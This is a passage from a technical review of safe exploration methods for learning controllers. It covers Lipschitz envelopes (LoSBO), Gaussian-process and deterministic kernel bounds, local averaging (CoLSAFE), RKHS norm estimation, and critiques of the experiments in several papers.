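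This advantage depends on E being almost exactly right. If an engineer cautiously sets E to 0.12, the interval can never become narrower than 0.04. The advantage also depends on errors coming close to their limits reasonably often, which may be rare with a good sensor. Huang and colleagues use that frequency to derive a condition for when Lipschitz interpolation should eventually do better or worse than other methods. They also prove that the midpoint estimate converges to f everywhere as the measured inputs fill the space, if L is large enough and random errors can come arbitrarily close to both limits.

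### LoSBO: the envelope certifies and the GP chooses

Fiedler and colleagues brought the envelope into safe exploration in 2024 with Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). Bayesian optimization is the search for a function's best input with the help of a statistical model, usually a GP. LoSBO changes one line of SafeOpt. Where SafeOpt extends its safe set from the lower end of a GP interval, LoSBO extends it from the reading itself. After a trial at x_t with reading y_t, the new safe set is

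S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ { x : y_t − E − L·d(x, x_t) ≥ h }.

The GP remains, but it only chooses among inputs that the envelope has already certified, by the same rules as in SafeOpt.

The proof of safety is short. Every input in S₀ is safe by assumption. Suppose every input in S_t is safe, and take an input x that the latest reading adds. If ε_t is the error of that reading, then

f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − L·d(x, x_t) = y_t − ε_t − L·d(x, x_t) ≥ y_t − E − L·d(x, x_t) ≥ h.

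So x is safe, and by induction so is every input the learner tries. The argument doesn't use β or the kernel, so a learner that picked its trials at random from the safe set would be just as safe.

That makes β an ordinary tuning parameter. Fiedler and colleagues could therefore use β = 2 throughout their 2024 simulations of LoSBO without justifying it, and the simulations had no safety violations. If exploration is too cautious, an engineer can raise β halfway through a run or re-estimate the kernel's length scale from the data collected so far. In SafeOpt, either change would alter which inputs count as safe. Menn and colleagues included this re-estimation in their 2025 simulations of the steering task, before trying their method on the real car.

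Menn and colleagues also extended the proof to several safety functions, as the steering task required. A setting enters the safe set only if the bounds on every safety function certify it. The tracking score needs neither L nor E, because a bad score alone is not dangerous.

SafeOpt has to check its candidates on a grid, which has a trillion points if each of six settings takes 100 values. Apart from the initial safe set, LoSBO's safe set is simply a collection of balls, one around each trial whose reading was high enough. Fiedler and colleagues use this shape in a variant that drops the expanders and needs no grid. It searches each ball for the input with the highest μ + βσ, moving uphill from several starting points, and then tests the best input found across all the balls. In 2024 they ran it on test functions with two, six and ten inputs. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in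 safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, still recommend it for problems with a moderately large number of settings.

### Rougher functions and uneven noise

Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. The square root of x, for example, becomes infinitely steep as x approaches zero. It still satisfies a weaker condition named after Otto Hölder,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)^p,

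with an exponent p between 0 and 1. Fiedler and colleagues point out that their proof works unchanged if this expression replaces L·d. More generally, any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero will do. The certified radius becomes ((y − E − h)/L)^(1/p). With p = ½ and the numbers from the first example, it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25.

The noise limit can also vary between inputs and trials, and it can differ for readings that are too high and too low. Only readings that are too high can make the learner unsafe, since readings that are too low just make it more cautious than necessary. If a sensor can read up to 0.5 too low but at most 0.1 too high, the learner subtracts only 0.1, and the radius in the example grows to 0.55.

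### Why E may be twice the true noise limit

Even when E equals the true noise limit, a safe trial can look like a violation. Suppose errors can be as large as 0.2 and the learner tries a setting near the edge of the safe set, where f is 0.05. An error of −0.15 gives a reading of −0.1, which is below the threshold of zero. The engineer sees only the reading and may trigger an emergency stop.

Fiedler and colleagues avoid these false alarms in their tests by setting E to 2b, where b is the true noise limit. The rule then certifies x only if y_t − 2b − L·d(x, x_t) ≥ h. Since f(x_t) is at least y_t − b, the Lipschitz bound gives f(x) ≥ h + b, so any later reading at x is at least h. Readings in the initial safe set can still fall below h, because f may lie anywhere above h there.

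The extra margin also preserves the guarantee if the engineer has underestimated b by up to a factor of two, although false alarms can then recur. In the first example, the margin reduces the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.4. Fiedler and colleagues leave the choice between b and 2b to the user, who knows the consequences of a false alarm.

### Premises an engineer can judge

The main argument for this approach is that practitioners can judge its assumptions. Menn and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the assumptions behind a safety guarantee, but they want practitioners to be able to tell whether those assumptions are realistic. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the result can change when an input changes slightly, which engineers already think about when they adjust a setting. A noise bound limits the error in a sensor's readings. An engineer who is unsure of either value can round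 it up, which makes the resulting safety bound more conservative but keeps it valid.

For safety alone, LoSBO requires strictly less than the original SafeOpt, which strengthens the case for Lipschitz bounds. SafeOpt needs L, and its multiplier, from Srinivas and colleagues, needs noise with a known bound. LoSBO keeps these two assumptions but drops the norm bound B, the kernel and the requirement that the noise average to zero. The later SafeOpt variant doesn't need L, so a user who chooses LoSBO over that variant swaps one kind of knowledge about f for another.

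The guarantee also doesn't weaken as a run gets longer. There is no failure probability δ to divide among the trials, and an extra reading can narrow the envelope but never widen it. As long as the errors stay within E, they may depend on one another, on the input or on the learner's earlier choices. Milanese and Novara argue that statistical assumptions such as uncorrelated noise are difficult to test reliably and fail once the model is only approximate.

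This makes the premises easier to discuss, but they may still be false. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe themselves say practitioners have to judge them case by case.

### No proof of full exploration

Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best safely reachable input. In SafeOpt, repeated trials at an expander raise the lower end of its GP interval, which the algorithm then uses to certify new inputs. LoSBO deliberately does not use the GP to certify inputs, so its GP interval at an input can become very narrow without the safe set changing.

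A learner can get stuck at its starting input. Suppose L = 2, h = 0, errors are at most 0.1, and the learner uses E = 0.2 to avoid false alarms. If the value at its only starting input is 0.08, the highest possible reading there is 0.18. This is below E, so the learner never certifies a second input, however often it repeats the trial. A valid GP lower bound would rise towards 0.08 and eventually certify inputs up to almost 0.04 away.

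GP intervals that are too narrow can also limit LoSBO's exploration. If the interval at an input near the edge of the safe set lies below the true value, the algorithm may rule out a trial there as unable to expand the set, and never run it.

Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they saw none in their experiments. They don't regard the missing proof as a serious problem, because a user who is unhappy with the exploration can adjust β. A larger β widens the GP intervals, which helps an overconfident learner but not the learner stuck at 0.08, whose obstacle is E. A user also can't easily tell whether the safe set has stalled or is complete. That may be acceptable for someone who just wants a better controller than the one they started with, but it matters more for a robot that has to find out everywhere it can safely go.

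### No certainty under unbounded noise

The other drawback is that no E is certain to hold when the noise is unbounded. If the errors are normally distributed and E is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 100 independent readings is too high by more than E is about 13%. If such a reading leads LoSBO to certify an input as safe, later, more accurate readings cannot reverse this, because the lower envelope always keeps the most favourable reading at each input and the safe set never shrinks.

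A user who knows the standard deviation of the noise can still choose E for a planned number of trials. By the tail bound that gave the GP multiplier for finitely many inputs, setting E to 4.3 standard deviations is enough to keep all errors below E with probability 99% over 100 trials, and 5.3 is enough for 10,000. The extra width is modest, but the guarantee is now probabilistic and requires a statistical model of the noise, though still not of f.

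## Methods that combine the assumptions in other ways

GP intervals and the Lipschitz envelope assume different limits on f and on the measurement errors. Either limit on f can be paired with either limit on the errors, which gives four combinations.

| | Random errors (sub-Gaussian, scale R) | Bounded errors (none larger than E) |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm at most B | GP confidence intervals, valid with probability 1 − δ | Deterministic kernel bounds, always valid |
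| Slope at most L | Local averages, valid with probability 1 − δ | Lipschitz envelope, always valid |

The noise assumption determines whether the guarantee has a failure probability, and the smoothness assumption determines which constant the user has to know, B or L. Even a guarantee with no failure probability holds only if the constants are right. The remaining two combinations are deterministic kernel bounds and local averages.

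### A GP-shaped interval without probability

Suppose first that the measurements contain no noise, and set λ = 0 in the GP formulas so that the mean passes exactly through the readings. If the RKHS norm of f is at most B, then at every input x

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y) · σ(x).

This is a GP interval with the square root as its multiplier β, but it has no failure probability. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, give a short proof. Of all the functions that pass through the readings, the GP mean has the smallest norm, and the square of that norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. Now add the unknown value f(x) to the data as if it were one more reading. The smallest possible squared norm rises to

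yᵀK⁻¹y + (f(x) − μ(x))² / σ(x)².

Since f itself passes through all these points, this sum is at most B². Rearranging gives the bound.

The readings therefore use up part of B², and the square root of the remainder is the multiplier. Suppose the kernel variance is 1, B = 2 and there is a single reading of 1.2. The reading uses 1.44 of B² = 4, which leaves a multiplier of √2.56 = 1.6. At an input whose kernel value with the measured one is 0.5, the interval is 0.6 ± 1.39. A reading of 2 would use all of B² and determine f everywhere. If the reading were 2.1, B must be too small for this kernel, just as L or E must be too small when Lipschitz bounds cross.

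Maddalena and colleagues also prove that adding a noise-free reading never widens the interval at any input. The bound is much older than safe learning. In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) trace it to work by Weinberger and Golomb in 1959.

### Allowing for bounded errors

When the readings are noisy, the model should no longer pass through all of them. Maddalena and colleagues assume each error is at most E in magnitude and bound the distance between f and a smoothed model by the sum of three terms. The first is the noise-free bound, with yᵀK⁻¹y replaced by the smallest squared norm of any function that passes within E of every reading. The second is the largest shift the errors could cause in a model that passes exactly through the readings. The third is the distance between that model and the smoothed one.

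The second term can be very large. For example, with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1 and readings at 0 and 0.1, the model that passes through both readings predicts the value at 0.5 by extending the line between them. This gives the readings weights of about −3.6 and 4.5, so errors of E and −E can shift the prediction by about 8.1E. Adding the three terms also assumes that all three reach their worst values at once, which may be impossible.

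Lahr and colleagues found the exact worst case for a slightly different noise limit. They limit the total squared error, which they call its energy, to a known number W. If no single error exceeds E, then W = tE² is a valid choice after t readings. The learner now has two limits, ‖f‖² ≤ B² and Σεᵢ² ≤ W. For any positive number λ, together they imply

‖f‖² + Σεᵢ²/λ ≤ B² + W/λ.

Under this single combined limit, f(x) can be at most μ(x) + βσ(x), where

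β² = B² + W/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

and μ and σ are the usual GP mean and standard deviation with noise variance λ. The matching lower bound is μ(x) − βσ(x).

Every positive λ gives a valid bound here, so λ is no longer an estimate of the noise variance. The user can try many values at each input and keep the tightest bound. Lahr and colleagues (2025) prove that the best λ recovers the exact worst case under the two original limits. The probabilistic form of the GP theorem does not allow this search, because it covers only one λ fixed in advance.

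The earlier worked example shows how much λ matters. With B = 10, errors of at most 0.1, λ = 0.01 and one reading, the computable GP bound gave an interval of ±1.4 at the measured input. If the reading is 1, the deterministic formula with the same λ gives ±1.0. Lowering λ to 0.0001 gives ±0.14, and as λ approaches zero the interval shrinks to ±0.1, the error limit. A smaller λ would also narrow the probabilistic interval, but only to about ±0.5. Away from the measured input, the best λ is larger, and most of the width again comes from B.

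The errors can be correlated, biased or adversarial. A sensor that always reads 0.05 too high breaks the premises of the probabilistic theorem but not of this one. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, the user can choose W so that the total stays below W with a chosen probability, and the bound then holds with that probability. However, averaging no longer helps much, so the probabilistic intervals eventually become narrower if the errors are independent with mean zero. The 2025 theorem also treats the error as a fixed function of the input, so it cannot use two different readings at the same input.

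### A separate limit for each error

*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction and allows several noise limits at once. Each limit has its own λ and can apply to one error or a group of errors. The result is still a GP interval, but the assumed noise variance can differ between readings. Minimizing over all the λ values again gives the exact worst case.

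This theorem contains the earlier results as special cases. Limiting the total squared error gives the 2025 bound. Limiting each error separately gives the optimal bound that Paul Scharnhorst and colleagues published in 2023, which previously required a constrained optimization. Two other published formulas are the same bound with λ fixed at E² or at tE². Fixing λ this way makes them wider than necessary, though still valid.

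Lahr and colleagues tested the bound in a simulation of a drone's acceleration at different tilt angles. Wind disturbed the measurements within a flat ellipse, by up to 4 units horizontally but only 0.5 vertically. Earlier bounds had to replace this ellipse with a separate limit for each direction of acceleration. On a scale where the optimal bound for the ellipse scores 0 and the bound before any data scores 1, the optimal bound for the separate limits averaged 0.19 with 1,000 measurements. A quick formula that adds separate error terms averaged 0.71, so most of the initial uncertainty remained.

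In the same test, more than 95% of the best λ values went to infinity, which amounts to ignoring the corresponding readings. When data are dense and errors can take any value within their limits, only a few readings determine the worst case, much as in the Lipschitz envelope.

Deterministic kernel bounds can replace the probabilistic ones in the exploration loop without changing the rest of the loop. *KPC* (2021) uses them to keep a system with unknown dynamics within its constraints. It learns several models from noisy data and treats each prediction step separately. All of these methods still need B and the right kernel.

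### Averaging nearby readings

The fourth combination needs only a slope limit L and random errors of scale R. Its usual estimator, which Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in 1964, is a weighted average of the readings near x:

μ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight wᵢ depends on the distance between x and xᵢ, and is zero if that distance exceeds an averaging radius r. In the simplest version, every reading within the radius has weight 1. Papers on this method call the weighting function a kernel and write λ for the radius. This kernel is not an assumption about f, so a poor choice can widen the interval but cannot invalidate it.

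The error again has two parts. Every reading in the average comes from an input at most r away, where f differs from f(x) by at most Lr. The average can therefore be off by at most Lr even without noise. This part is called the bias. The rest is an average of random errors, which the self-normalized inequality from the GP proofs can bound. For n equally weighted readings within the radius, Murali and colleagues obtain a total width on each side of

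Lr + R · (√(1 + n)/n) · √(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + n)/δ)),

where |S| is the number of states. The factor 2 inside the logarithm is there because they estimate two functions, safety and reward. This width holds with probability at least 1 − δ at all states and after all trials.

With the settings from the experiments on a 20 by 20 grid (L = 0.08, r = 1, R = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the width is 0.33 after one reading. It falls to 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, but it cannot fall below the bias of 0.08. A smaller radius reduces this bias but leaves fewer readings to average, so the noise term shrinks more slowly.

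The bias term is often too pessimistic because it is calculated as if every reading were a full radius away in the direction in which f changes fastest. The formula adds Lr even if all the readings come from x itself, where the true bias is zero. The learner then subtracts L times the distance between two states when it uses the lower bound at one to certify the other, so it allows for the slope twice. The Lipschitz envelope allows for it once, using the actual distance to each reading, but requires a bound on the error in every reading.

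### CoLSAFE: SafeOpt with a local average

*A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* introduced CoLSAFE in 2023. It keeps SafeOpt's safe set, expanders and maximizers, but replaces the GP interval with a local average and the width above. The original SafeOpt already needs L, so CoLSAFE removes the norm bound B without adding another smoothness constant.

The 2023 proof bounded the noise for one setting and one trial at a time. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, extended it to all settings and trials together, which introduces a logarithm of the number of settings into the bound. They also proved that, for any target width β̄ greater than the bias Lr, CoLSAFE stops after finitely many trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, its final setting scores within 2β̄ of the best one that the learner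 could safely reach if it knew the safety functions to within 2β̄. LoSBO has no comparable guarantee. CoLSAFE can have one because repeated readings eventually narrow its interval to the target width, however inaccurate the first few were.

Both papers report tests of CoLSAFE on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, with two controller parameters free to vary. In the 2023 test, SafeOpt certified a larger region as safe than CoLSAFE did within 410 episodes. The 2025 test used a shorter length scale in CoLSAFE's weighting function. CoLSAFE had a relatively large safe set after one trial and stopped expanding it by trial 60, while SafeOpt took longer but again ended with a larger safe set. Baumann and colleagues say that how fast the safe set grows early on depends on the chosen settings and is difficult to generalize.

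They then tuned three stiffness settings on a real arm, starting from the manufacturer's controller. CoLSAFE had no failures and improved the arm's score faster than SafeOpt did. In a further comparison of weighting functions, equal weights did better than a Matérn function, which is popular for GPs. Neither function affects the safety proof, so the engineer, unlike a GP user, could choose between them on performance alone.

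### CoLSAFE-MDP: a learner that has to travel

In September 2026, Murali and colleagues adapted the method to a learner that moves through a finite set of states. Their version, CoLSAFE-MDP, explores much as SafeMDP does but uses local averages instead of a GP. It starts collecting reward once the uncertainty in its certified region is low enough. Only the safety and reward values are unknown; the learner knows in advance where every action leads, so the guarantee does not cover cases such as a rover whose wheels may slip.

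The paper reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as a GP method, with no violations. That ratio comes only from the Mars simulation, where the counts were 1,979 and 674. The terrain was a 40 by 40 grid with 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells. The paper does not explain the figure, and without an explanation the ratio is weak evidence about how much terrain each method certified as safe.

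The baseline was SNO-MDP, which Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui published in 2020. Murali and colleagues ran it with an early-stopping rule, which ends the expansion of the safe set once the best policy leads back into the certified region. Stopping early naturally means that it certifies fewer states. It also seems to have reduced its reward, since its final policy earned a mean reward of 0.57 on Mars, compared with 0.98 for CoLSAFE-MDP. The team also had to change the baseline's published settings to reproduce its earlier results.

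Both methods used the same settings on Mars as on the synthetic grid, where the safety values were random. CoLSAFE-MDP therefore kept L = 0.08, which on Mars limits how quickly the steepness of the ground can change with distance. A value chosen for a random grid may not hold at the rim of a crater. The run without violations is encouraging, but it does not test the theorem, which assumes that L is correct. The baseline's single violation is weak evidence about GP bounds in general, because its kernel settings were not chosen for this terrain either.

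On the synthetic grid, neither method had a violation, and they found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations to expand its safe set but less computing time. Murali and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, describing their method as more conservative and needing more measurements but less computation. The better choice depends on whether measurements or computing time are scarcer. CoLSAFE-MDP may well suit a rover that has a small processor and measures continually as it drives, but it probably doesn't suit a car on a test track, where each reading takes a whole lap.

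### What the calculations cost

Fitting an exact GP requires solving a system of equations with one unknown for each reading. The time to solve it from scratch grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take eight times as long. Adding one reading to an existing solution is faster, but the time still grows with the square of that number. This is negligible for the 15 laps of the car experiment, but it matters for a robot that learns its own dynamics, because the robot may take a new reading at every time step.

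A local average needs only one pass through the readings, and a suitable data structure can shorten that pass. CoLSAFE-MDP stores three running totals for each state on its grid: the weighted sum of the readings, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. A new reading changes these totals only at states within the averaging radius, so the update time doesn't depend on how many readings came before. However, the method needs memory for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

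The measured differences are large:

| Test | Local average | GP method |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the last trial, robot arm, 2023 | 12.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Choosing the last trial, robot arm, 2025 | 12.3 s | about 1 hour |
| Whole exploration phase, Mars, 2026 | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Reward phase, Mars, 2026 | 35.0 s | 75.9 s |

The cubic growth in GP computation cannot by itself explain why the run took an hour. With 410 readings, solving the GP equations once takes at most about 70 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Most of the time must come from repeated calculations, probably over the many candidate settings that SafeOpt has to check. A better implementation might close much of the gap in running time for data sets of this size, although the GP's computing time would still grow faster with the number of readings.

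Deterministic kernel bounds can take even more computation than an ordinary GP, because they require an optimization at each input. In the drone simulation with 1,000 measurements, Lahr and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 303 seconds to compute the exact bound with a general-purpose solver. Their method ran 100 steps in 5.1 seconds and reached 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the optimal bound and 1 is the bound before any data. Stopping early is safe because every choice of λ gives a valid bound. The user can also discard readings to save time, since the bound holds for any subset of the data. The probabilistic theorems don't cover this case, because they apply only to data sets that grow.

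A more general answer from supporters of GPs is to approximate the GP. Baumann and colleagues objected in 2025 that approximations lose the theoretical guarantees. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues agree that earlier approximations had no error bound covering all inputs at once, and they supply one in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (August 2026).

A kernel such as the squared exponential is a mixture of sine and cosine waves in which high frequencies have very little weight. Keeping only the waves with the largest weights, on an evenly spaced grid of frequencies, reduces estimating f to estimating one coefficient for each of M waves, however many readings there are. The number of operations then grows with the cube of M instead of the cube of the number of readings, and adding a reading takes M² operations.

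The resulting interval is the usual GP interval plus an allowance for the discarded waves. If f has norm at most B in the space of the full, untruncated mixture, the discarded waves can change its value at any input by at most

2B · √(sum of the discarded weights).

The same error also enters the multiplier β, because the readings contain the discarded waves. For the squared exponential kernel, Jagdt and colleagues give a formula that bounds the sum in advance, so the user can choose an acceptable error and keep enough waves to meet it. As M grows, the interval approaches that of the full GP. The waves on the grid repeat after a fixed distance, so the method treats f as periodic. To limit the effect, Jagdt and colleagues make this period longer than the region of interest, by a factor of 1.2 in their control tests.

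Jagdt and colleagues tested the approximation on a simulated pendulum, using the predictive controller of Koller and colleagues. The approximation explored similar regions to the full GP and gathered about as much information, averaged over 50 runs. Their graph of run times shows that its time per control step hardly changed with the number of initial readings, unlike the full GP's, so it saves time only for larger data sets. Its run times also varied more, because the number of waves needed to meet the same error target differed between runs.

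The pendulum has only three inputs: angle, speed and motor torque. The number of waves rises steeply with the number of inputs. If the method has to keep frequencies up to the tenth in every direction, it needs 21 waves for one input, about 4,200 for three and about 5 million for six. With six inputs, computation time that grows with the cube of M is a worse problem than computation time that grows with the cube of the number of readings.

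## Which smoothness constant can be known beforehand

GP guarantees for a fixed function need the norm bound B, and Lipschitz guarantees need the constant L. Someone has to supply either number before the first trial. Fiedler and colleagues argue that practitioners can judge whether a value for L is reasonable, whereas nobody knows how to find a reliable value for B. Their case against B is strong, but their case for L is weaker because engineers have had to estimate L in practice too.

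### Where a value for B would have to come from

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound on the norm from knowledge of the system in realistic cases.

Some of the formulas apply to any kernel. They approach the norm through finer and finer sets of inputs, using the exact value of f at each input. Stopping at a finite set generally underestimates the norm, and the learner does not know the exact values.

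Another formula covers common kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. It splits f into waves and adds up their squared sizes, with a larger weight for higher frequencies. This explains what the norm measures, but to compute it, an engineer would have to know how much of f lies at every frequency. Because of the weighting, a high-frequency ripple too small to matter for safety can account for most of B. For a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2, doubling a wave's frequency from 20 to 40 radians per unit of distance doubles its slope but multiplies its weight in the norm by about 160,000.

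Most users of kernel methods never have to know the norm of f. Proofs of how fast an ordinary regression method learns usually assume only that this norm is finite, whereas a safety guarantee requires knowing its value.

Fiedler and colleagues object to the engineer picking a very large B, because the learner may then never leave its initial safe set and because nobody knows what counts as very large. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives exact norms for simple functions between −1 and 1, and some of these norms support the second objection. The table lists them beside each function's steepest slope.

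| Function | Steepest slope | Norm, Matérn ν = 1/2 | Norm, ν = 3/2 | Norm, ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 1 | 1.53 | infinite | infinite |
| x² | 2 | 1.59 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| exp(−x/2) | 0.82 | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| sin(2πx) | 6.28 | 4.50 | 21.2 | 64.7 |

A function's slope is the same whichever kernel the user picks, but its norm can vary widely. The sine wave stays between −1 and 1, yet B = 10 is well above its norm with the first kernel and far below it with the third. Smoother kernels don't always give larger norms, as the exponential shows. The norm also depends on the length scale. Fiedler and colleagues point out that f can have a finite norm for one length scale and lie outside the space for another.

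### From B to L, but not back

A norm bound does imply a slope limit. For any f in the RKHS,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

With a squared exponential kernel of variance 1 and length scale ℓ, the expression under the root is 2(1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between the inputs. Since 1 − exp(−u) is never more than u, this is at most d²/ℓ². If ‖f‖ ≤ B, it follows that

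|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (B/ℓ) · d,

so L = B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant. For B = 10 and ℓ = 0.5, it is 20. No smaller value would do for all functions with norm at most B, because one of them reaches this slope at a point.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) use the first inequality to remove L from SafeOpt. Their safe set extends from each certified input by the norm bound times the square root above, so the algorithm needs only one smoothness constant. The drawback is that the norm bound can allow very steep slopes. Their usual kernel is a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and length scale ℓ = 0.1, for which the slope limit is √3·B/ℓ. A norm bound of B = 5 therefore allows slopes of up to 87 on an interval of length 1.

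A slope limit does not generally imply a norm bound. The function |x| has a slope of at most 1, but the squared exponential kernel's space contains only analytic functions and |x| has a kink at zero, so no B is large enough to bound its norm. Even the constant function f(x) = 1, whose slope is zero, lies outside that space, although a user can handle constants by subtracting them first.

Kinks are common in safety functions. For example, one of the self-driving car's safety functions depends on the largest sideways error in a lap. As an engineer changes a setting, the largest error can move from one bend to another, and the function usually has a kink where this happens.

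For the usual kernels, the space contains functions arbitrarily close to the one with the kink, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation error shrinks. An engineer who uses one of these functions still has to choose a bound on the norm, and also has to allow for the approximation error.

There is an exception for the roughest kernel in the table. With one input between −1 and 1, ν = 1/2 and a length scale of 1, the norm has a simple formula:

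‖f‖² = ½ [ f(−1)² + f(1)² + ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx ].

If f never exceeds M in size and its slope never exceeds L, then ‖f‖ is at most √(L² + 2M²). For the sine wave, this bound is 6.4 and the true norm is 4.5. So here an engineer can derive B from two familiar quantities, M and the Lipschitz constant L. With two or more inputs, even this kernel's space excludes some functions with a simple kink.

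### Why trials cannot supply the number

Measurements can show that B or L is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough. Suppose the readings at two inputs 0.1 apart are 1.0 and 0.4, and each has an error of at most 0.1. The true values then differ by at least 0.4, so L is at least 4. It could still be 40, because f may drop and recover between the two inputs. Likewise, noise-free readings give only a lower bound on the norm of f, which is the smallest norm of any function that fits them. The norm of f can be any amount larger.

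Researchers have proposed ways to estimate the Lipschitz constant L from samples since at least 1973. Fiedler and colleagues reject these methods for safe exploration because every sample already has to be safe, so the learner would need L to collect the samples used to estimate it.

The missing data may also be the most important, as an example from Tokmak and colleagues shows. Suppose each step multiplies a system's distance from its target by the controller setting a. If the system starts at distance 1, then after 100,000 steps it is within 0.00005 of the target with a = 0.9999, but about 22,000 away with a = 1.0001. Data from stable settings alone would show almost none of this change.

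This is less of a problem for L than it seems. If the settings vary continuously, f has to cross the threshold h on any path from a safe setting to an unsafe one. LoSBO's safety proof therefore still works if L limits the slope only where f is at or above h. The same argument doesn't work for the norm, because cutting f off at h would usually create a kink.

Tokmak and colleagues instead compute a separate norm bound for each of several small cubes around the trials. The norm of f on part of the domain is never larger than its norm on the whole, and it may be much smaller if the steep part lies elsewhere. Their earlier paper, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), already treated the norm as local, but it had guarantees only for the norm estimate. The 2025 paper also proves that the resulting exploration is safe.

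### Estimating the norm with random functions

That proof depends on an extra assumption that links f to random functions the algorithm generates. After each trial, the algorithm builds 1,000 of these functions in the RKHS, each a sum of about 500 kernel functions. Some coefficients make the sum fit the readings to within noise, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. The algorithm calculates the norm of each sum, discards roughly the largest 8% of the norms, and takes the largest remaining one as B. A neural network can raise this value as a precaution, but the proof doesn't depend on the network.

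The norm of f is assumed to be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of these functions. If so, with 99% confidence, B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. Combined with δ = 0.01 for the measurement noise, this guarantees that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 89%.

Tokmak and colleagues concede that f is one fixed function and that their assumption amounts to a prior on f. The user now chooses how to generate the random functions instead of choosing B directly, and this choice largely determines B at the start. For example, before any readings constrain them, 500 independent coefficients between −1 and 1 give an average squared norm of 500/3, or a norm of about 13.

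This makes their main numerical test less demanding than it looks. The method underestimated the norm for only two of 200 generated functions with norms between 1 and 10. But all the norms were below 13, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a norm of 50. The measured inputs also came from the whole domain, including parts a safe learner could not have reached.

The method may still be better than guessing B blindly. On one test function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the best input in the time allowed with B = 25. The new method avoided both problems. The team then used it to tune two controller settings on a real Furuta pendulum, which is attached to a rotating arm and has to balance upright. They had no unsafe trials in 30 iterations.

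### Extrapolating the norm from a dense grid

Wenzel and colleagues track how the norm estimate grows as data become denser, without using random functions. They fit the smoothest possible function through noise-free values of f on a grid, compute its norm, and repeat this on finer grids. The norms rise towards that of f. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap shrinks in proportion to a power of the grid spacing. The theory of this faster convergence, known as superconvergence, lets them fit a curve to the norms and extrapolate to zero spacing.

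For example, suppose the squared norms are 18, 19 and 19.5 as the spacing halves each time. The increases are halving too, so the squared norms approach 20 and the norm is about 4.5.

The convergence theorem is exact, but Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to a finite grid is partly heuristic. In their tests with known norms, the estimates were accurate to within about 0.1%. A second version of the method is meant to give an upper bound. The paper says it always did, but in its table the bound for the sine wave with the roughest kernel is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880.

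The method assumes that f has a finite norm and the extra smoothness, though the user doesn't have to know how much extra. If f were outside the space, the norms would grow without limit, which the authors consider easy to detect. The method works for Matérn and similar kernels but not yet for the squared exponential. It also needs noise-free values on a dense grid covering the whole domain, which limits it to functions of a few inputs. The authors used up to 513 points for functions of one input and 6,561 for functions of two.

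A safe learner that has only a real machine cannot collect such data, and Wenzel and colleagues don't suggest that it should. Their control example is a rule for running a chemical reactor. A computer can evaluate this rule anywhere by solving an optimization problem, with no risk to a real reactor. They estimated the rule's norm as 46 and fitted a faster approximation through 50 points. The resulting error bound held at all 10,000 grid points they checked.

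### Replacing the noise assumption

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, keep the norm bound but do not require the noise to be sub-Gaussian. Instead, the user must be able to draw random samples of the noise, for instance from a computer model of the sensor. The noise may have heavy tails, so that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, and its size may depend on the input.

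At each trial, the algorithm draws simulated errors and uses the largest as a limit on the real one. In the experiments, each real error should exceed its limit with a probability of at most 10%, with 99.9% confidence that this holds for all trials. With a single unknown function, this requires 71 simulated errors at the first trial and 158 at the hundredth. The algorithm then combines the limits into the multiplier β as if every error could reach its limit at once, so it loses most of the benefit of averaging.

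This approach doesn't help with B. The theorem assumes that the user knows the norm of every unknown function, and the team set it to 1 in all their experiments, including one with a simulated robot arm whose true norm nobody had worked out. The arm completed 200 trials without a violation, which is encouraging but doesn't show that 1 was correct.

Their comparison under heavy-tailed noise is also unfair to the standard method. That method ran an unsafe trial, but the team had set its noise scale to R = 0.00001. The actual noise scale was one fifth of the input value, which is far larger almost everywhere. No value of R strictly covers heavy-tailed noise, but a realistic one would have made the standard method much more cautious.

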